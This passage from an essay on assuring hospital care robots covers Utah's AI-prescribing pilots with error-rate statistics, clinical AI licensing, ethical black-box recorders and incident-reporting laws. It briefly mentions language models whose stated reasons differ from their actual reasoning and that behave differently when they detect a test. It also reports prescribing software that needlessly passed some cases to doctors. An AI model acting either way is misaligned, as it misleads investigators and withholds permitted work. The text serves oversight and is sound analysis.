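The reply shows that evidence about process can justify trust. But the process for flight software includes testing each requirement, and engineers know the correct output for each test. The process makes up for the fact that engineers can't run enough tests, but not for a failure to know what the software should do. The 737 MAX's software met its requirements, but those requirements were wrong, and the software contributed to two crashes. Most disputes about a care robot are about its requirements, which is the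 area where aviation's process has been weakest.

Flight software also has a record of decades in service, and machines built under IEEE 7000 have no comparable record. That is not enough reason to reject them, because regulators approved the first flight software without such a record. But those regulators did insist on designs in which no single failure should be catastrophic. A hospital could follow their example by accepting a process certificate for a robot with a small role, whose mistakes a nurse can notice and undo. It could also tell patients that the certificate covers how the supplier worked. The hospital would then have to build a service record for the robot. This is harder than in aviation, where a crash is impossible to miss, because a patient whom the robot wrongly overrode may never complain.

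## Releasing the machine in stages and investigating its failures

Hospitals entrust patients to staff without proof that the staff will always act well. A newly qualified nurse starts under supervision, takes on more as she shows she can handle it, and loses the right to practise if she proves dangerous. Some researchers want to introduce AI into medicine in the same way. A hospital could try this with a care robot, provided somebody notices the robot's mistakes and can find out why it made them.

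### The licensed professional

A patient usually can't check a doctor's judgement as she could check a calculator's answer, and nobody has analysed the doctor part by part, the way engineers analyse an aircraft. She relies on the doctor's licence. To get it, the doctor had to pass examinations and practise under supervision, and the authorities can take it away if the doctor's record is bad enough.

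Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, propose licensing clinical AI along similar lines. American device rules work best for a narrow tool from one manufacturer. A general model may come from one company, get further training from a second and use add-ons from a third, and it is unclear which of them answers for the result. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from a health research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out the parallels:

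| Part of the licence | Doctor or nurse | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Accredited degree and national exams | Technical tests of each listed ability |
| Supervised practice | Clinical training | A supervised pilot in an accredited centre |
| Scope | Approved services, patients and degree of independence | Approved functions, patients and degree of autonomy |
| Continuing checks | Further education and periodic tests | Yearly tests on updated questions, and reports of clinical results |
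| Discipline | Fines, retraining, suspension or loss of the licence | Probation, compulsory repairs, suspension or loss of the licence |

Three other health researchers, Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter, endorse the idea. According to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, they think licensing is especially important for systems that set their own goals and act without supervision.

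Supervised practice and a limited scope carry over to machines fairly well, because a supervisor can watch what a robot does without knowing how it works. Examinations carry over less well. People who examine nurses can concentrate on what is hard for humans and take the rest for granted. A language model may pass the hard part and still fail at something obvious, so its exam would have to include many questions that are too easy to be worth asking a nurse.

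A licence also works partly because nurses have human motives. Most nurses don't want to hurt anyone, and those who might be careless have reason to fear losing their jobs. Charisi and colleagues point out that a machine's motivation to act ethically comes from its designers, its users and regulators. Suspending a robot protects patients but doesn't deter the robot, so the penalty has to fall on a company that could have built it better. The licensing proposal would therefore make the developer liable when an AI acts with more autonomy, and the supervising clinician and the hospital liable for riskier functions under closer supervision.

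The biggest difference is that robots are copies of one another. Suppose one nurse in 1,000 wrongly treats a patient's silence as consent, and each nurse meets one silent patient a week. Among 1,000 nurses, about one patient a week is wronged. If 1,000 identical robots replace them, and there is one chance in 1,000 that their shared design has the same fault, the average is still one patient a week. But the robots will wrong either nobody or 1,000 patients every week.

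Copying the software has advantages too. A thousand robots can gain in a day the experience that would take one nurse years, and one repair can correct them all. But suspending the software takes every robot off the wards at once, whereas a suspended nurse's colleagues can cover for her. Unless the hospital keeps enough staff to manage without the robots, it will be reluctant to suspend the software even when it should.

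### Utah's prescribing pilots

On 5 October 2026 a company called Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. An adult fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles with her phone, and the software chooses from a list of approved creams and other topical treatments. It doesn't offer pills or treat severe acne. This is hardly a moral machine, but a hospital could copy the way the company is releasing it:

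| Stage | Patients | What a doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| 3 | Later patients | Reviews a sample |

Accounts of the review schedule differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. In a post quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), the company promises reviews at least weekly, then monthly reviews of a 10% sample plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor. It also promises that two doctors will independently check the prescriptions of each of the first 100 patients. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written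 approval.

The state's 12-month contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), relaxes certain rules for the company but does not endorse the product. It also forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, notes that a state cannot waive federal law and asks whether the software is a medical device that needs federal approval.

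#### What 100 and 500 patients can show

If the first 100 prescriptions contain no errors, the formula for a run without failures gives an upper limit of 3% on the error rate, with 95% confidence. After 500 the limit is 0.6%. It is also worth working out how easily a faulty system could get that far:

| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 100 cases | Chance of no errors in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
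| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | Practically none |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

The first stage is good at catching a system that is wrong once in 20 cases, and the second would probably catch one that is wrong once in 100. But a system that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would more likely than not reach the third stage without harming anyone. If it then treated 100,000 people, it would harm about 100 of them.

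The company doesn't have to score perfectly. With 95 agreements in 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%. Some disagreements will be trivial, such as a preference for one cream over another, and a single percentage doesn't separate those from dangerous ones. The ban on serious adverse events does separate them, but only if the harm appears before the stage ends, and the first two stages may last as little as four and eight weeks.

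Agreement is also a doubtful measure if the doctor sees the machine's answer before forming her own, since people tend to go along with machines. She may also have a legal reason to agree. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a study in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the story included no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient who sued, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it. A hospital could get a more reliable comparison by having the doctor record her decision before she sees the machine's answer.

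In the third stage, most mistakes will escape review. If reviewers check a random 10% of prescriptions and recognise every mistake they see, the first one they catch will be, on average, the tenth the system has made. This holds whether mistakes are common or rare.

Ten bad acne prescriptions are tolerable because patients can usually stop using a cream, but moral mistakes are often harder to undo. If a care robot reveals a patient's secret to her family, they will still know it after the hospital reviews the mistake the next day. A hospital should therefore decide how far to relax supervision for each kind of decision. It might let the robot repeat reminders without approval after 100 good results, but require a nurse to approve every disclosure for as long as the robot is in use.

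#### Results so far

Utah has more experience with an earlier pilot, which began in January 2026. In this one, software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the first five months' results as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

| What the AI did | What the reviewing doctor thought | Requests |
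|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information, such as lab results | 65 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Agreed that it needed one | 193 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Thought this was overcautious | 87 |

The software erred towards caution fairly often, which the state welcomed in a new system. But the doctors agreed with only 91% of the recommended renewals, which would not meet the acne pilot's 95% target. The results also don't show how many of the 65 doubtful renewals would have hurt anyone.

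Utah sets a different target for each company. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes a third pilot, run by Legion, which needs more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests (at most four disagreements) and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Stricter targets make sense for psychiatric drugs, but a licence would mean more if everyone knew in advance what score each kind of work required.

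Utah's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the state had made it. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members called for its immediate suspension. The state refused, saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that officials receive detailed monthly reports and can cancel the pilot if it misses its safety targets. The refusal was reasonable at that stage, but it would be much less reasonable once doctors were checking only a sample of renewals.

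According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford also worries that the contract doesn't make clear how far Doctronic would be responsible for injuries, and that a company whose product is already in use may be able to change it substantially without the scrutiny it faced at first.

A draft law that Utah published on 24 November 2026 deals with some of this. According to Nonalgorithmic, a doctor's review would count as "meaningful" only if the doctor judged each output for the individual patient before it reached them, and had the time, information and authority to reject it. Checking a sample, or letting the machine go ahead unless somebody stops it, would not count. Software that acts without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement like Nolla's, so the later stages of these pilots would remain experimental.

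The draft would also treat whoever controls such software as a health care provider. A patient could sue any one of the controllers for the full damages. This directs the threat of punishment at people, who, unlike a robot, can fear it and act to avoid it.

### How aviation learns from failures

Airlines can learn from a crash because the aircraft carries a record of it. Large aircraft have had flight recorders since 1958. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first recorders stored little more than the time, navigation data and the movements of the controls, while modern ones store over 1,000 kinds of data. After the Lion Air crash in 2018, investigators learned from the recorder that the 737 MAX's two angle sensors had disagreed by about 20 degrees.

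Most countries with large airlines assign accident investigations to a body that is independent of the airline, the manufacturer and usually the regulator, because the regulator may be partly at fault, as the FAA was with the 737 MAX. Under international rules, the investigators' only purpose is to prevent future accidents. Courts can deal with blame separately. Witnesses have less reason to hide their mistakes from someone who isn't trying to punish them. Investigators who aren't looking for a culprit are also more likely to ask why a competent pilot made a mistake.

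Winfield and Jirotka add that an investigation is a social process as well as a technical one. If the public sees it as impartial and robust, it can bring closure after an accident and prevent lasting suspicion of the industry.

Aviation also learns from accidents that nearly happened. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. It removes their names, and the FAA generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. NASA suits this job because it cannot discipline anyone.

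The Lion Air crash shows the harm an incomplete report can do. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft. They switched off the motors that moved the tail and landed safely. But in their note to the mechanics, they did not mention switching off the motors, or the stall warning that had shaken the captain's control column for most of the flight. The mechanics did not find the real fault, and the aircraft crashed after taking off the next morning.

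When investigators find a dangerous fault after an accident, the regulator can order every owner of that type of aircraft to repair it or stop flying, which helps protect other airlines from the same fault. Compulsory repairs could be much faster for robots, since a supplier can send new software to every hospital overnight. But the update could spread a new mistake just as fast, so the repaired robot should repeat at least a short version of the original stages.

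### The ethical black box

*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) argues that using social robots without investigating their accidents would be as irresponsible as flying without air accident investigation. Investigators would need the robots to carry recorders, and in 2017 Winfield and Jirotka proposed one, which they called an ethical black box. It stores what the robot sensed, decided and did, with the date and time, but doesn't judge any of it.

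The 2022 draft standard turns the proposal into a specification. Each recorder holds one entry that identifies the robot and the person responsible for it, one that works as an index, and a long series of entries about what happened. An entry can include:

- the position a motor was told to reach and the one it actually reached
- touch, distance and temperature readings
- sound clips and camera pictures
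- text that the robot received and its replies
- a code for the robot's decision, and the reason for it

Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

An investigator could use these entries to distinguish faults that look alike from outside. Suppose a patient fell and the robot did not help her. If the camera picture shows her on the floor but the entry contains no decision to help, the fault lies in how the robot understood the picture or chose what to do. If the robot decided to go to her but its wheels never reached the commanded position, the fault is mechanical.

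Two features of the draft standard would limit its use for moral questions. First, recording the decision and its reason is optional, as is recording nearly everything else about what happened. A recorder could meet the standard while storing only the time and a code for detecting corrupted data. Second, new entries replace the oldest when the memory is full. A recorder with room for a million entries, writing one a second, would keep less than 12 days of records. That is long enough for a crash, which people notice at once, but a daughter who visits once a month might find that the record of her mother's complaint had been overwritten. The hospital would have to choose between keeping sound and pictures for longer and protecting the patients' privacy.

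#### A mock accident

Researchers have tried the idea in a series of staged accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one of them. In February 2024, volunteers in Bristol acted out an incident in a warehouse. "Paul", wearing a powered frame that helps the arms lift, got into a scuffle with his co-worker "Mike", who fell and hurt his back. Paul then kept working alone, against his manager's advice, and a box fell on his face. He claimed that the frame had stopped responding.

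Two other volunteers, who knew nothing of the plot, investigated. They inspected the scene and interviewed six people, including a paramedic and the manufacturer's representative. Then they read the data that the recorder had stored every second.

Every reading in the data dropped to zero at the moment Paul fell, which showed that a power failure had caused the second accident. The organisers had secretly arranged the failure. The investigators recommended a design that doesn't freeze under load when the power fails, and a rule that nobody works without a supervisor.

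The investigators could not settle whether Paul had pushed Mike. The recorder showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that he hadn't. But because of a real fault that day, it had not stored the signals from the sensors on Paul's muscles, so they had little confidence in that answer. They recommended an alarm for failed sensors.

It was a single exercise with a simple machine, and the organisers knew what had caused the power failure. Still, comparing the two accidents shows that the recorder worked best on the mechanical question. The moral question was whether Paul pushed Mike on purpose, and even complete muscle data could have shown only that he pushed him, not that he meant to hurt him.

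### Investigating a moral error

A crash inquiry starts from the agreed fact that something went wrong. Suppose instead that a patient refuses her medicine twice, the robot calls a nurse, and the patient complains that it had no business doing so. The recorder may show exactly what happened without showing whether it was a mistake. If the hospital has given the robot a written rule, such as calling after a second refusal, an investigator can at least sort the complaint:

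| Finding | Example | What may need to change |
|---|---|---|
| The robot broke its rule | It called after one refusal | The decision software |
| It followed the rule on false information | It mistook a cough for a second "no" | The sensors, or the component that interprets speech |
| It followed the rule on true information | The patient clearly refused twice | The rule itself |

Investigators can handle the first two findings much as they would handle a fault in an aircraft. With the third, people who disagree about the rule will also disagree about whether there was an error. The investigator should send the complaint to whoever adopted the rule. If she closes the case because the robot "worked correctly", the hospital won't learn that its patients object to the rule.

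If the robot has no written rules, she has nothing to compare its decision with. She could describe the case to several experienced nurses, without telling them what the robot did, and ask what they would have done. If all of them would have left the patient alone, the robot probably made a mistake. If they disagree, the complaint shows at most that the robot should have passed the case to a person.

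It is also harder to separate prevention from blame, as aviation does, when a robot makes a moral error. Investigators can call a crash an accident without accusing anybody. But calling the robot's decision a moral error means accepting that it wronged the patient, who may reasonably expect an apology as well as a software update. The hospital could still protect staff who report the robot's mistakes, as NASA protects pilots, because a nurse who switched the robot on may fear being blamed.

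#### Finding the real reason

An investigator also needs to know why the robot decided as it did. If the robot follows written rules, the recorder can store the rule that applied and the facts the program used, which together caused the decision. If the robot uses a language model, the recorded reason may be only the model's own explanation, which can differ from its actual reasoning. An investigator who trusted that explanation could order the wrong repair.

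Researchers can't yet settle the question by examining the network's insides. But if the recorder has stored everything that the model received, and the supplier has kept the exact version and settings, an investigator can rerun the decision instead of relying on the robot's explanation, which would be impossible with a nurse's decision. Suppose that the robot calls the nurse in 18 of 20 repetitions, but in only 3 of 20 after the investigator deletes a note describing the patient as "difficult". That is strong evidence that the note influenced the decision, even if the robot wrote that it was worried about a missed dose.

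An exact repetition also avoids the problem of models that behave differently in tests, because the model receives the same information as it did on the ward and cannot distinguish the two. Once the investigator changes something, the model might be able to detect the test, and she has to guess which changes are worth trying. She also can't use this method if the supplier has deleted the old version, as it might after an update. A hospital should require the supplier to keep every version for as long as patients can complain about it.

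### What companies have to report

Several governments now require some AI companies to report serious incidents. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Utah has narrower but more detailed requirements. Legion's monthly reports must cover accepted and refused renewals, agreement with doctors, complaints and adverse outcomes, according to TechRepublic.

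The public has learned little from the two broader laws. The AI Act does not require the AI Office to publish the reports. California keeps them out of its public records, and its first yearly summary is not due until 2027. Utah's much smaller pilots have produced more usable evidence, because the state asked for the number of decisions as well as the number of failures, both of which are needed to calculate an error rate, and then published results.

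Companies that run driverless cars have had such a duty for longer. In 2021 the American road safety regulator ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The car hit her and stopped. It wrongly classed the crash as a side impact and then pulled over, as its software required after some collisions, dragging her about six metres.

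After one failure, Cruise changed the software in all 950 of its cars. But the company left the dragging out of its first reports to the regulator, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. A duty to report depends on the honesty of the company that holds the record, and this is a good reason to let an independent investigator read the recorder directly.

Most of these duties concern deaths, injuries or large-scale danger, and a robot could wrongly override a patient without causing any of them. The AI Act comes closest to covering such a case, because its definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. However, the EU has postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, and somebody would still have to recognise the breach.

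A hospital would therefore have to look for such cases itself. Suppose patients refuse medicine 2,000 times in a month and the hospital receives three complaints about the robot. The hospital asks an independent reviewer to interview the patients in 100 randomly chosen refusals, and the reviewer finds two cases in which the robot wrongly overrode the patient. That suggests about 40 such cases in the month. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 5 to 140, but even 5 is more than the number of complaints.
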